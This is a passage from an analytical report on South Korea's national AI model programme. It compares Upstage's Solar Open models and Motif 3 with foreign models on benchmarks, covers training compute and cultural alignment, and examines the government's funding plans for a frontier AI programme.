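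Outside tests of flagship foreign models are less favorable to the Korean side. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 7,500 logic puzzles in English and Korean. Some puzzles were direct translations, while others used Korean kinship terms, traditional calendars and units of measurement. One author works for Lablup, Upstage's partner, and another for Sionic AI, whose chief executive had accused Upstage of copying.

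| Model | Translated puzzles, English | Translated puzzles, Korean | Korean cultural puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.6% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 75.8% | 73.7% | 67.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.6% | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| Solar Open 1 | 14.7% | 17.4% | 15.9% |

The flagships scored only slightly lower when the same kinds of puzzle were in Korean. They also did far better than Solar on the cultural puzzles, which mostly require applying rules rather than remembering customs. These results don't apply to Solar Open 2, which reasons much better than its predecessor. But they are a reason for caution about company benchmarks, because in Upstage's own tests Solar Open 1 had beaten gpt-oss-120b on CLIcK by six points at the same medium reasoning setting.

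Choi and colleagues did find weaknesses in Korean. In one type of puzzle, a model must decode a message by breaking syllables into their component letters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English puzzles and 5.7% of the Korean ones, although the two versions are not exact equivalents. Solar Open 1 solved none of the Korean puzzles. Its efficient tokenizer may be a handicap here, because packing whole syllables into a token hides their letters.

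None of this measures the feel for nuance that Kim promised in December. The best outside evidence on nuance favours Solar, but there is very little of it. Over three days in July, Solar Open 2 won nine of 13 decisive blind votes on aib.vote. It beat Claude Sonnet 5 once and Kimi K3 three times, and lost to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Excluding two votes against another Upstage model, Solar won eight of 11. If each vote had even odds, it would do at least that well about one time in nine. The site's operators call the sample far too small to rank models, but they were struck by how natural the Korean was and thought some answers read as if written for Koreans from the start. One user also praised the language but found factual errors.

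### Do foreign models judge by foreign standards?

A model can write perfect Korean and still give an answer that most Koreans would find wrong. For example, it might call the sea between Korea and Japan the Sea of Japan rather than the East Sea, without mentioning that the name is disputed.

Upstage's evidence is a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. The judges preferred Solar on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek on 26.6%, and called the rest ties. The gap is too large to attribute to luck unless the turns came from only a few conversations. Solar won 21.2% of turns because DeepSeek had made a factual error or produced garbled text, while DeepSeek won 8.5% because Solar had done so.

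Solar's largest margins were on alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage says this is because the right answers depend on culture: which view of a contested Korean issue to take, which claims to state without hedging, and which requests count as harmful. It argues that good Korean does not stop a model from "defaulting to a foreign frame". The two models were about even on usability, which fits that explanation.

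The result is hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were. Upstage says they did not know which model had written each answer, but its account leaves out whether they were people or an AI model, how many there were, and whether they worked for the company. It also includes no example of a contested question. The model's public description page, Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, omits the comparison.

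Using DeepSeek as the comparison also favors this argument, because Chinese developers work under Chinese rules on political content, and Korea and China dispute parts of their shared history. A Korean model could do better than a Chinese one on questions about these topics and still have no advantage over an American one.

One outside test suggests that developing a model in Korea is not enough to make it better at handling Korean perspectives. *North or South?* (2026) compares how well models handle South and North Korean perspectives on society and culture. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average accuracy, while K-EXAONE, a Korean model from LG AI Research, was among those that lagged. K-EXAONE may have done worse mainly on the North Korean questions, which matter less to Kim's argument. Still, it should have done better if training in Korea reliably gave a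 model a Korean point of view.

Upstage had to teach Solar this point of view deliberately. Late in Solar Open 1's training, Upstage used separate models to reward answers that treated Korean history and social issues in a way it considered culturally appropriate. Koreans disagree about many of those issues, so someone at Upstage had to decide which answers to reward. A Korean company is probably better able than a foreign one to make such choices, and easier for Koreans to hold to account. But it could make the same choices when adjusting a foreign open-weight model.

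### Would adapting a foreign model be enough?

The usual way to adapt a model is continual pre-training, which means taking a model that someone else has trained and training it further on a large body of text in the target language. *HanjaBridge* (2025) cites successful examples in Korean, Japanese and Southeast Asian languages. *Optimizing Korean-Centric LLMs via Token Pruning* (2026) cites work that added Korean tokens to English-centred models before training them further, which also addresses part of the cost problem.

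Adapting an existing model to Korean takes far less text than training a new one. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes further training on about 194 billion tokens, 90% Korean and 10% English. The English was included to preserve the model's existing skills. Solar Open 2 trained on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times as many.

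Some foreign models need little adaptation. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) reports on converting Orion, an older open-weight model from the Chinese company OrionStar, to a more widely supported format. The converted model scored 66.87% on a Korean general-knowledge test, more than seven points above the next-best model of its class on a Korean leaderboard. The chat versions from before and after conversion scored almost the same on a similar test, so the Korean ability came from the original Chinese model.

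Upstage itself has shown how useful existing weights can be. It copied 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters from Solar Open 1. In a trial, a slightly smaller model that reused weights this way needed 42% less text to reach a given level of error early in training. Starting from a complete foreign model would save much more, but the national project's rules forbid it.

Training from scratch still has advantages for Korean. Upstage could design the tokenizer around the language, and it knows what went into the training data, whereas an adapted model may keep foreign assumptions that nobody thought to look for. Training from scratch may also explain why Solar's prose reads so naturally. But Upstage has published no test of whether an adapted model would do worse, and it wrote in January that adding languages to existing models "deserves systematic study". The obvious experiment is to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash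 further on Upstage's Korean data and compare it with Solar. Without that training, DeepSeek was already within 0.4 points of Solar on the six public tests.

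## Can a country of Korea's size keep up with the leading models?

Kim told reporters in June 2026 that Korea could compete globally despite the contest between the United States and China. Whether he is right depends on which foreign models Korea has to match. Korean teams have built good open-weight models on small budgets, and in August one of them had the best model from outside the US and China. But no Korean model is close to the leading ones, and the government now calls parity with American companies unrealistic.

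### Kim's case

Kim starts from the claim that Korea has every layer of the industry, from chips to applications. This was official thinking a year before he said it. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit*, written in mid-2025, attributes the same "full-stack" argument to Ha Jung-woo, then the president's AI adviser. Ha also wanted Korea to offer a "Third Way" to countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia that distrust both the US and China, by developing AI with them as well as selling it.

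The claim that Korea can keep up is strongest on data centres. In July 2026 Korea announced a $919 billion plan to build 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. Kan and colleagues think the timetable is achievable, but expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Korea will probably have the buildings and power to train very large models, but it is less clear whether Korean developers can outbid American ones for that capacity.

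Kim's "big shrimp" would rely on customers in countries that don't want to depend on the US or China, and other companies want the same customers. *미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* (장, 2026) describes how Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI present themselves as a third source of models, with much the same promises about data control and local languages.

Upstage has since partnered with one of them, Cohere. Kim signed the agreement in Seoul on 16 November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026). Upstage will add its document-processing software and two commercial models, Solar Pro and Solar Mini, to North, Cohere's platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). Customers will be able to run the combined product on their own machines or in a private cloud, and the companies plan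 to sell it across the Asia-Pacific region.

The deal with Cohere gives Upstage a foreign sales partner, but it does not show that many countries were approaching Upstage, as Kim said. Press accounts of the briefing do not name any of these countries. The Diplomat found that potential partner countries doubted whether Korean models were competitive, and that some sceptics expected those countries to use a Korean offer mainly as leverage in talks with Washington or Beijing.

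Kim also set two targets in June. The finished Solar Open 2 would score at least 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Upstage would have the best open-source model by the end of 2026.

### How far behind is Solar?

Upstage reported a score of 44.4 for the preview of Solar Open 2, and Kim called it an official score from a credible outside evaluator, according to ZDNet Korea's account of the briefing. By August the finished model's score was 37.4, according to LLMBase's *Solar Open2 250B*, which republishes Artificial Analysis scores. The score fell mostly because the index changed.

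Design for Online's *Solar Pro 2 (Non-reasoning)* gave that Upstage model an index score of 13.6 in June. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Solar Pro 2 (Non-reasoning)* gave it 7. Upstage had released the model a year earlier, so the lower score probably reflects a harder version of the index.

| Model | Score in June 2026 | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
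| Solar Pro 2, without reasoning | 13.6 | 7 |
| Solar Open 1 | 21.7 | |
| Solar Open 2, preview | 44.4 | |
| Solar Open 2, finished | | 37.4 |
| Motif 3 | | 47 |
| Three leading models | | 61–63 |

The ministry's marks also suggest that Solar scored 37.4 rather than 44.4 on that version of the index. Motif 3 scored 47 and received 11.9 of the 25 points available, so the ministry apparently divided index scores by four. The four teams' average of 9.48 points therefore corresponds to an average index score of about 38. If Solar had scored 44.4, the LG and SK Telecom models would have averaged about 30, but the ministry said that all four models scored above 31. With Solar at 37.4, the other two average about 33, which is consistent with the ministry's statement.

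In August, Solar Open 2 was about 10 points behind Motif 3 and about 25 behind the leaders. Kan and colleagues say a gap of 10 points or more has almost always meant a step change in ability, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. By that rule, Motif 3 was at least one step behind the leaders and Solar two.

The leading models have changed since the Korean evaluation. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and all three came out after the evaluation. The index may also have changed again, because by September Opper's *Solar Pro 2* labelled a score of 7.5 as coming from a previous version.

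Upstage has still improved very quickly. Design for Online's *Solar Open 100B (Reasoning)* put Solar Open 1 at 21.7 in June, so the preview of its successor roughly doubled the score in about half a year. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best open-weight model, China's GLM-4.7, had 42 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, the version Upstage used. Solar's preview would have ranked first among open-weight models then, but others had moved further ahead by the time Upstage built it.

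Upstage advertised a score of 98% on τ²-Bench, which tests how well agents use tools while dealing with a customer. Fable 5 scored 98.5% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 96.2%. These very different models score almost the same, so the test is too easy to rank them.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Solar Pro 4, the latest of the commercial models. Its hallucination rate fell to 24%, from 88% for the previous version, largely because it attempted only 41% of the questions, down from 92%. The share it answered correctly stayed at about 19%. A business would rather have a model that declines to answer than one that gives a wrong answer, but Solar Pro 4 doesn't seem to contain much more knowledge than the previous version.

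### How much computing power did Solar use?

A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each training token, about two to process the token and four to learn from it. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Solar Open 1 has 12 billion active parameters out of 102 billion, and Solar Open 2 has 15 billion out of 250 billion.

- Solar Open 1: 6 × 12 billion × 19.7 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations
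- Solar Open 2: 6 × 15 billion × 11.9 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate leaves out failed experiments, generating synthetic text, and the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. But for the main training run, the better model used about a quarter less computation than its predecessor.

American companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI, the research group whose list of notable models the ministry cites, has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 400 times as many as for Solar Open 2, and today's leading models may well have used more.

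Upstage made up some of the difference with better design. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a trial in which a small model with the new architecture reached a set score on a general-knowledge test after 210 billion tokens, compared with 671 billion for the old architecture. Upstage adapted an important part of the new design, a more efficient way of handling long texts, from Moonshot's published work on Kimi Linear. A company a year behind the leaders can save a lot of money by reading what others have discovered. It would lose that saving if it caught up, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing.

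### What does Motif 3 show?

The best evidence that Korea can compete comes from Motif, a rival of Kim's that has fewer than 30 people and has raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. This is plausible, since Motif joined the project in late February and published the model in July. Running 768 chips for five months takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the estimate implies a price of a little over $5 per chip-hour. The $15 million excludes salaries and the 11.75 billion won (about $9 million) that the state provided for data.

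For this money Motif beat the best open models from Nvidia and from Thinking Machines, an American startup that raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Kan and colleagues add that open models are neither company's core business. They conclude that every major country can afford to train a nearly state-of-the-art open model.

They are probably right, which means a country of Korea's size can build a useful model. But Motif 3 was about 15 points behind the leaders in August. Its cost shows how cheaply a good team can reach a level that others have already passed, but it is a poor guide to what the next 15 points would cost.

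The ministry then eliminated Motif. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said it had outstanding technology but did worse than the others on usability and applicability, according to Lee. Kan and colleagues call the decision "baffling". They object that the users knew which model they were testing and may have favoured famous companies. They also think that some of the experts' categories, such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", suited large companies.

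The ministry also divided the index by four, so Motif's 10-point lead over Solar was worth only 2.5 points out of 100. That lead was a step change in ability, but it counted for half as much as the 5-point gap between the teams that users liked most and least.

The ministry has a case, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, as Kan and colleagues concede, and a model that people dislike using is a poor return on public money. But if the ministry was going to let users' opinions outweigh a lead that large, it should have hidden the models' names from those users. Kan and colleagues now fear that Motif will have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

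### Is Korea third in the world?

On the day it dropped Motif, the ministry said the project was strengthening Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers. The claim was true on one published ranking, the Artificial Analysis index, where Motif 3 was tenth and the highest-ranked model from outside the United States and China.

Korea ranks third when countries are compared by their single best model, but that comparison is a poor guide to its researchers, its investment or how widely people use AI. The ranking also depended on Motif, the team that had just lost its state support. The next-best Korean model was Solar Open 2, so without Motif a French or Canadian company would need a score of about 38, rather than 48, to overtake Korea.

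Kim's claim was narrower than the government's AI G3 slogan. On 30 May he announced on Facebook that an unfinished version of Solar had passed 40 points on the index, according to aiscroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. Only American and Chinese laboratories had reached that score before.

### What the critics say

According to The Diplomat, some Korean startup founders thought from the beginning that the country should stay out of the race to build the biggest models, which they saw as a money pit. They wanted to make specialised products for medicine, law and finance, and regarded American models as cheap tools rather than threats. The Anthropic order has since made those tools look less dependable, and Motif has shown that a good model need not cost a fortune. But the founders also doubted that the market wanted a national model, and that objection has held up better.

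Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national project's models once a Korean frontier model exists. He told The Korea Times that the government might do better to concentrate its resources on the frontier. His reasoning is awkward for Kim, because a customer who would leave Solar for a better Korean model would presumably also leave it for a better American one. Upstage seems to understand this. Timely, the agent platform it bought this year, offers 70 models from 12 companies, including Solar.

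Kim's answer is to own a service that needs a model. In June he estimated that Solar would get 100 million requests a day if Daum's 10 million daily visitors each made ten searches. People reading a search summary don't choose the model behind it, so Daum can guarantee that people use Solar but not that they prefer it to other models.

Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, argues in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies. That would help them win other buyers, but public bodies might end up with weaker models than they could otherwise have. Hwang Eun-jin, research director of Upstage's partner Lablup, told 김미정 of ZDNet Korea that small companies can't afford to run very large models even when the weights are free. Hwang wants smaller models and cheap access to chips.

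Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objects to the goal. Choi points out that the national project was already supposed to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A team that spends a year matching today's best model finishes a year behind. Choi wants the government to say what the new programme should achieve and by when, consider upgrading existing models, and avoid paying twice for the same data.

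The duplication in chips looks tolerable, since the ministry still plans to give each of the two finalists 1,000 GPUs through 2027, compared with 10,000 newer ones for the frontier programme. Duplication in data may be a bigger worry, because the frontier programme has 800 billion won to spend on data and the older programme has already bought a lot of it.

### Would ten times the money be enough?

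The government now agrees with Kim that its support was too small. In an interview reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu said that 1,000 GPUs for each company could not keep Korea within reach of frontier models. The new programme, due to begin in March 2027, was to receive 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. On 2 December parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for the effort.

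The 4.6 trillion won frontier AI programme is almost exactly the tenfold increase that Kim requested, based on Kan and colleagues' estimate of about $350 million for the whole national model project. Nothing shows that he caused it. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that he had proposed the programme himself, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026). The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said that the ministry had submitted a draft budget on 29 May, 18 days before Kim's briefing. Kim had already been making the request to officials in private, so the dates don't rule out some influence.

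Upstage may not get the money. Bae said the ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the national project's two finalists, but changed its mind because giving 10,000 chips to a company that had been getting 1,000 would look like favouritism, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry will instead invite applications, including from companies outside the project, and buy shares rather than give grants. It expects to choose the recipients around February, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Ryu has said the finalists deserve some consideration, but has not said how much.

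The plan also needs private investment, 11 trillion won by Park's account. In 2025 the government twice failed to find a private partner for a 2.5 trillion won national computing centre, partly because it insisted on a 51% stake. 유 (2026) complained in October, in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, that companies still could not tell what they would gain from the frontier programme.

Even if the money arrives, Ryu does not expect Korea to catch up with the American companies. He told 안 that they were too wealthy for Korea to compete with on equal terms, but that it could aim to come close to China's best open models. Korean companies can already download those models for free, so the 4.6 trillion won would mostly pay for a fallback in case Chinese releases stop, and for a team able to build the next model. Ryu said the ministry was still asking experts what result would convince the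 public that the money had been well spent.
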